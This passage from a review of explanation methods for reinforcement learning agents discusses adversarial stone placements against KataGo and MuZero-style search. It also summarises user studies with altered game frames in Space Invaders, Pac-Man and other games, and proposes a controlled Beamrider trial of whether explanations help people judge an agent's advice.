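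| Simulations | Wrong move, one stone | Wrong move, up to two stones | Wrong value, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% | 58% |

A small amount of search made the moves easier to attack with one stone, and the success rate did not fall sharply until the search reached 50 simulations. The often-quoted 58% is the success rate for causing wrong values, while the rate for causing losing moves was 68%.

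MuZero's search can correct a network that gives the wrong move a higher probability, but only if it tries the better move early enough. Suppose a good move has an average return of 0.8, a bad move has 0.4, and the search scores untried moves as 0. Altering the position lowers the network's probability for the good move from 80% to 20%. The search then first tries the good move on the tenth simulation, but still uses 35 of its 50 simulations on it.

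If the alteration lowers the probability to 5% instead, the search does not try the good move until the 75th simulation. A search limited to 50 simulations therefore never tries it, and the agent plays the bad move. The researchers describe a similar case in which KataGo missed a winning move after 50 simulations because the network gave it too low a probability.

An explanation that reports only a flip in the network's preference therefore omits the two things that matter most for a planner, how far the original action's probability fell and how long the agent searches. A sensible test would run the search on the altered picture with, for example, 1, 10, 50 and 200 simulations and report the number at which the search stops choosing the new action. The Go results do not show how often a flip in the network's preference survives search, because the attacks on the searching program looked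 for positions that fooled the search.

MuZero may also differ from KataGo, which searches with the real rules of Go. In MuZero, an altered screen can distort every future its learned model predicts, including the returns meant to correct the network. Guei and colleagues did not test whether planning still makes up for the model's errors on screens altered to mislead it.

Three amateur players looked at 100 examples of the attacks and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. Errors that remain after a search are harder for a person to spot. The players could identify the resulting move as a mistake in every case when the network played alone, but in only 70% of cases when the program had searched.

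These positions would make odd explanations. Although it may be true that "KataGo would have played elsewhere if there had been a stone in that corner", this is useless to someone who wants to understand the game. The examples did lead the researchers to suspect that the networks relied too heavily on the most recent move, which they tested by averaging the network's policy over two versions of the same position that differed in the order of the moves. Against KataGo's network alone, the averaging reduced the success rate of one-stone attacks on its choice of move from 84% to 58%, and that of attacks with up to two stones from 100% to 89%.

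## Experiments with people

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people use adversarial explanations of a MuZero-style agent, and Woods and colleagues did not run one. But researchers have tested several related kinds of explanation on people, including altered game screens and videos of what would have happened after a different action.

Success can mean at least four things in these experiments. A user who sees a Beamrider frame in which the obstacle has moved might find the frame realistic, correctly predict what the agent will do next, or notice that the agent has a flaw. The frame might also help her steer better with the agent's advice, which is the purpose of a decision tool. Success on one of these measures does not guarantee success on another, since a user can predict every move of a bad agent and still crash by following it.

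Some studies require less of participants than any of these. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), participants looked at saliency maps from three video games and answered yes or no to whether each map was reasonable and matched their own understanding. People probably find a map reasonable when it highlights what they would have looked at themselves, whether or not the agent's decision depended on it.

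### Spotting an agent that cannot see its own ship

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) explains agents that play Space Invaders without planning. In the game, the player's ship moves along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of aliens.

To alter a frame, a network first compresses it into 16 numbers. During training, a second network learns to predict the agent's action probabilities from these numbers, while the first learns to prevent this. Ideally, the 16 numbers then describe only the parts of the scene unrelated to the agent's choice. A generator redraws the frame from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities, so changing the probabilities should change only the parts related to the choice.

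Setting the new action to 100% would produce odd pictures, because the agent rarely gives such probabilities. The program instead looks for a nearby latent state that favours the new action a′, by minimising

‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − π(a′ | w))

Here w₀ is a compressed version of the agent's latent state for the real frame, and w is the version the program adjusts. The first term keeps the two close, and the second falls as the new action becomes more probable. The generator then uses the action probabilities for the final w. The program never feeds the finished picture back to the agent, so the agent might not take the new action if it saw the picture.

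In the first experiment, 30 people without expertise in machine learning played the game for five minutes and then rated 30 frames from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Frames from the game averaged 4.97, altered frames 4.00, and frames from a stripped-down version of the generator 1.93. The difference of almost a point between the first two was not statistically significant, but the lack of significance does not show that they look equally real.

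For the second experiment, Olson and colleagues trained a flawed agent by hiding the part of the screen that contains its own ship. The flawed agent scored about as well as the normal one, and the flaw was not obvious from its play. Sixty people watched a video of each agent and said which one they thought had a malfunction. They then studied ten frames with explanations for each agent and answered again.

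Half of the participants saw altered frames. The other half saw nearest neighbours, which were real frames from a recording of 25 million. For each situation, the program looked at recorded frames in which the agent had taken a different action and picked the one with the most similar latent state.

| Correct answers, out of 30 | Altered frames | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is flawed, after the videos | 17 | 19 |
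| Which agent is flawed, after the explanations | 27 | 14 |
| What the flaw is, after the videos | 0 | 0 |
| What the flaw is, after the explanations | 18 | 5 |

The altered frames clearly helped, and the nearest neighbours seem to have confused people. Olson and colleagues write in one passage that both helped people identify the flawed agent, but their counts show a drop for the nearest neighbours. Someone who guessed both the agent and the hidden object would be right 12.5% of the time, so 5 out of 30 is barely better than chance. Both groups spent extra time thinking about the agents, so time alone cannot explain the improvement in the first group.

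The nearest neighbours were realistic, but they often differed from the original frame in many ways, such as the number of aliens, so people could not tell which difference mattered. The agent also made some random moves during the recording. Unless the program excluded those moves, the closest frame with a different action may often have been one where the agent would normally have chosen the same action as in the original frame.

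The altered frames worked because the ship never moved in the flawed agent's frames, and ten frames with an unmoved ship suggest that the agent ignores it. This is a good reason to show adversarial explanations in sets. But ignoring an object completely is about the easiest flaw to find this way. If a Beamrider agent misuses the sector number, the number will change in the frames, but it would also change for an agent that uses it sensibly.

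Olson and colleagues used a different generator setting for the flawed agent's pictures to make the changes easier to see. Participants may have noticed that difference between the agents as well as the flaw.

Besides the altered frames, participants saw a third image that highlighted what had changed and, at the end, a chart that tallied their own answers about which objects each agent attended to. For the altered frames, participants most often said they had relied mostly on the highlights. All participants said the explanations were useful, including the group whose accuracy fell, so such opinions are poor evidence that an explanation works.

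### Telling three Pac-Man agents apart

An agent can receive the whole screen as input and still pursue the wrong goal. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) tested whether altered frames help people work out which goal an agent is pursuing. Their method, the fastest in the bike-sharing comparison, adapts image translation, in which a generator might turn horses into zebras. Here the generator turns frames in which the agent goes left into frames in which it goes right.

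One part of the training makes the pictures look real, and another makes them look like frames that go with the requested action. A third discourages unnecessary changes by minimising

‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁

This takes the original frame s, translates it to the new action a′, translates the result back to the original action a, and adds up the absolute differences from s. If the generator changes the background unnecessarily, it has to restore the original background when translating back.

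Huber and colleagues then checked by computer how often the altered frames made the agent take the requested action. They compared their method with that of Olson and colleagues, whose two Space Invaders agents they reused. The last column shows the rate expected by chance if every action were requested equally often.

| Agent | GANterfactual-RL | Olson's method | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, rewarded most for blue ghosts | 59% | 28% | 20% |
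| Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 49% | 20% | 20% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for avoiding ghosts | 46% | 20% | 20% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% | 17% |
| Space Invaders, flawed | 53% | 17% | 17% |

The older method did hardly better than chance in four of the five cases. The test may be partly responsible. The agents take four consecutive frames as input, and Huber and colleagues fed them the same altered frame four times, which removes all motion. But this problem affected both methods.

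Twenty-seven of the 30 people identified the flawed agent using a method whose pictures, in Space Invaders, mostly fail to change the agent's action as requested. A set of pictures can therefore reveal that an agent ignores an object even if few of them are individually faithful. But a user of a decision tool would need each picture to be right about the decision it explains, and a trial in which people find a flaw is little evidence of that.

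Eighty-one participants saw five frames for each of the three Pac-Man agents and chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to that agent's strategy. One group saw only the frames and the agent's actions, while the others could also move a slider that turned each frame into an altered version. Participants got one point per agent for choosing the right object and no wrong ones.

| Group | People | Average points, out of 3 |
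|---|---|---|
| No altered frames | 30 | 0.80 |
| Olson's method | 28 | 1.18 |
| GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

The GANterfactual-RL group did significantly better than the other two. Each group started with 30 people, but Huber and colleagues excluded participants who never looked at the altered frames, a rule that could not remove anyone from the group that wasn't shown any. The participants who remained in the two groups with altered frames were therefore probably more diligent on average. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the full GANterfactual-RL group would have averaged 1.45 points even if the seven people missing from it had averaged only 0.80.

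Understanding the agents better did not help people choose between them. In a second task, participants chose which of two agents should play for them if the goal was to score more points, and which if the goal was to survive longer. The three groups did about equally well. The right choice is not obvious in Pac-Man, because someone can understand an agent's strategy and still misjudge how well it works. The agent that avoided ghosts survived about nine times as long as the one that hunted blue ghosts, but it scored less than half as many points.

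People were no more satisfied with explanations from GANterfactual-RL than with none, and less satisfied with those from Olson's method. Some complained about visual errors in the pictures. People could well react the same way to adversarial explanations, since these alter pixels directly and nothing in the method makes the result look like a real frame.

### Predicting moves and inferring preferences

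An altered state may look realistic even if the agent could never reach it. The bike-sharing comparison used a search for reachable states that Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) introduced in *RACCER*. This search favours states that take few moves to reach, that the agent would probably reach by following its own policy, and in which the agent still takes the requested action when chance events in the game turn out differently.

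One experiment used a 5 by 5 grid in which an agent tries to shoot a dragon and must chop through trees and walls or go around them. For each of two agents, participants studied ten states with explanations, then predicted the agent's action in ten new states without explanations. The 63 people who had seen explanations from RACCER were right 76.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the 58 who had seen those from GANterfactual-RL.

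This difference is statistically significant but amounts to only about one more correct answer in 20. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it is possible that neither kind helped. It is also unclear whether reachability caused the difference. In this grid, the altered states from GANterfactual-RL led to the requested action only 58% of the time, compared with 100% for RACCER, so people may simply have learned more from RACCER's explanations because they were correct.

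As with Pac-Man, better predictions did not lead to better choices of agent. One agent avoided costly walls and the other chopped through them to save time. Participants had to pick the right agent for keeping costs low and the right one for finishing quickly. They chose correctly 53% of the time with RACCER and 59% with GANterfactual-RL, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

Predictions are harder to score when an agent has many options. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) describes a laboratory study in which 86 people saw an agent place pieces on a board of 36 squares. They were shown none, some or all of three displays of how the agent rated each square. If only an exact match counts as correct, a person who picks the agent's second choice scores no better than one who picks its last. Scoring a prediction by how highly the agent rated the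 predicted square would be fairer.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a method that changes the agent's action rather than the situation. COViz makes a simulated car take its second-best action once, lets it drive on for seven steps under its usual policy, and shows the result next to what really happened. A user who asks "why not left?" sees where going left would have led, but not which part of the scene led the agent to choose another action.

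Participants had to infer whether each of three cars prioritized speed, changing lanes or staying in the right-hand lane. Some saw COViz, some saw bars that split the car's expected reward into these three parts, and some saw both. The first experiment also had a group that saw only the car driving.

| Share of correct answers | First experiment (115 people) | Second experiment (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
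| Driving only | 31% | – |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination did significantly better than everything else in both experiments. The evidence for COViz alone is much weaker. Amitai and colleagues describe its results as better than random, but their sample question has two possible answers, and random guessing on such questions would be right half the time.

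In the second experiment, every participant saw all three kinds of explanation, and 53% ranked the combination last although it gave the best results. One participant called it too confusing. For adversarial explanations, the experiment suggests showing the altered picture together with the change in Q-values. The picture would show what the agent reacted to, and the Q-values would show how much reward it expected to gain or lose as a result. The experiment also suggests that designers should not drop the Q-values just because users say they prefer the picture alone.

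### Inspecting the search itself

In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) built an agent that, unlike those in the experiments above, searches ahead with a learned model. It plays Tug of War, a strategy game in which two players buy buildings that send out soldiers every 30 seconds. For each decision, the agent considers 20 of its own actions and 10 of its opponent's, then 5 and 3 in each resulting state, for a total of 3,000 predicted futures.

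Unlike MuZero, this agent plans with states that people can read, such as the health of each base and the number of soldiers in each area. A display shows the branch the agent rates highest and lets the user open others. Three of the system's developers and two of its designers spent about four hours looking for flaws. They looked only at games the agent had lost, and mostly at the moments just before its estimated chance of winning suddenly dropped.

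They found several predictions that break the rules of the game. In these predictions, a damaged base regained health, and soldiers appeared although their owner had no building that could produce them. The agent also kept planning after its own base had been destroyed, and still predicted some chance of winning. The group then wrote a script to search for the first error. In four of six lost games, the agent had predicted at its last decision before losing that a base would regain health.

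This is the only one of these studies in which people found errors in an agent's planning rather than in its perception or goals. It is also the least controlled, because it had no comparison group and the participants had built the system. Nobody tested whether the errors had caused the losses, and an impossible prediction can be harmless. The Gomoku agent, for example, kept playing well although its search tree contained impossible positions.

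The method works because a person can see the error at once when a base regains health. In MuZero's tree, the same error would be a few wrong numbers in a latent state. Lam and colleagues expect agents that plan in a learned latent space to be much harder to inspect. Adversarial explanations do not need readable latent states, but the user sees only the current screen, not the prediction that went wrong.

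### Following advice that is wrong

The table shows which of the four outcomes each of the main studies measured.

| Study | Realism | Prediction | Flawed agent | Better decision with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Huber and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Gajcin and Dusparic (RACCER) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Amitai and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
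| Lam and colleagues | No | No | Yes, by its developers | No |

The two studies with no entry measured whether people understood what an agent prioritizes, which is closest to prediction. None of the five studies required people to make their own decision while seeing the agent's recommendation.

That leaves out the main risk of a decision tool, which is that an explanation makes advice more convincing whether or not it is right. Suppose the agent recommends the better of two actions in a share q of all decisions. The user follows right advice with probability f and wrong advice with probability g. The share of correct decisions is then

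q · f + (1 − q) · (1 − g)

The following invented numbers assume that the agent is right 80% of the time.

| | No explanation | Explanation that persuades | Explanation that exposes errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 85% | 95% | 90% |
| Follows wrong advice | 50% | 80% | 30% |
| Decides correctly | 78% | 80% | 86% |

The persuasive explanation raises the user's accuracy from 78% to 80%, but the user now catches only a fifth of the agent's errors instead of half. Following the agent blindly would also give 80% accuracy. If rejecting right advice does 1 unit of harm and following wrong advice does 5, the persuasive explanation raises the average harm per decision from 0.62 to 0.84. A trial therefore has to report separately how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

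*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) describes the results of user studies on classifiers as ambiguous, and cites evidence that counterfactuals may increase false confidence compared with explanations that do not tell people what to change. An adversarial explanation could have this effect even when it is faithful. If the agent avoids a harmless object, the picture will show the object disappearing and the agent changing course. This looks like a good reason to avoid the object, so the user may start avoiding it too.

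Newer systems put the explanation into words, which could make wrong advice sound even more convincing. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to answer questions about an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. An operator can ask what a more conservative strategy would have done, and the system simulates it and describes the result. With GPT-4.1, the system picked the right explanation tool for 96.7% of questions. A useful answer requires the right tool, but an operator who always gets the right kind of explanation could still set the pumps badly.

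*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that accounts for wrong explanations. Participants predict an agent's next move, first without and then with an explanation, and say whether they think the explanation contains anything made up. Because the researchers know which explanations actually do, they can separate the effect of an error from the effect of noticing it. People can ignore an explanation they recognize as wrong, so unnoticed errors are probably more harmful.

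### A direct test of adversarial explanations

As in the proposed test of whether people can prevent losses, a trial could pause Beamrider in an emulator and let participants choose the next action before the agent plays on. Researchers could play out every possible action many times beforehand to find which one earns the most points, and therefore whether the agent's recommendation was right. The recommendations should come from the full agent, including its tree search.

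Participants would be divided at random into five groups:

| Group | What they see besides the paused game |
|---|---|
| No advice | Nothing |
| Advice only | The recommended action, the policy and the Q-values |
| Adversarial explanation | The advice, and a frame altered until the agent prefers another action |
| Another agent's explanation | The advice, and a frame altered in the same way for a different agent |
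| Saliency map | The advice, and a heat map of the original frame |

The fourth group is the most important control. It sees pictures that look just as convincing but explain a different agent's decisions. If these help as much as the real ones, people probably benefit from thinking about an alternative rather than from learning what this agent relies on. The comparison will be most informative on frames where interventions have shown that the two agents react to different things.

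Gajcin and Dusparic designed a similar control for ACTER, which explains simulated car crashes. One group saw which earlier action to change and what to do instead, while the other saw only which action to change. An extra group here could similarly see where the adversarial explanation changes the frame, but not how. This would test whether the altered frame adds anything to the highlights that many participants in the Space Invaders experiment relied on.

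The frames should be a random sample of clear cases, in which one action earns noticeably more than the others. The advice should be wrong about as often as it would be in real use. If half of it were wrong, people would soon learn to distrust it, and researchers would learn little from the trial about a tool that is usually right. With 100 decisions per person and an agent that is right 80% of the time, each participant would see 20 cases of wrong advice. A strong agent may make fewer clear mistakes, in which case the researchers could use an earlier version from training.

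Suppose people with advice alone reject 60% of the wrong recommendations, and the trial should detect an increase to 70%. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, this takes about 356 independent judgements per group. But 20 judgements by the same person are not independent, because some people are more sceptical than others. If the correlation between one person's judgements is a moderate 0.1, the 20 give as much information as about seven independent judgements. Each group would then need about 52 people, roughly twice as many as in most of the experiments above.

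The main results would be how many points people lose compared with taking the best action, and how often they follow right and wrong advice. Afterwards, they could predict the agent's action in new frames without explanations and say what they think it relies on. Training the agent to have a known bad habit, such as steering left whenever the display shows a certain sector, would help with this last question. People should rate realism last, so that the ratings do not draw their attention to visual errors while they are making decisions.

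The researchers should also check every picture in advance by rerunning the search on it, and record whether the agent takes the other action. They can then compare decisions made with faithful and unfaithful pictures. If people do equally well with both, the pictures probably do not help as intended. Any rule for excluding careless participants has to apply equally to all groups. Everyone should also get the same minimum time per decision, because people with a picture to study will otherwise think for longer.

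The explanations are intended for slower decisions by people who know their field, and a good result in Beamrider would leave that use untested. These experts may already have thought of most of the factors shown in the pictures, so an effect found among beginners at a video game could shrink or disappear. They may also be better at noticing when the agent's reason is bad.
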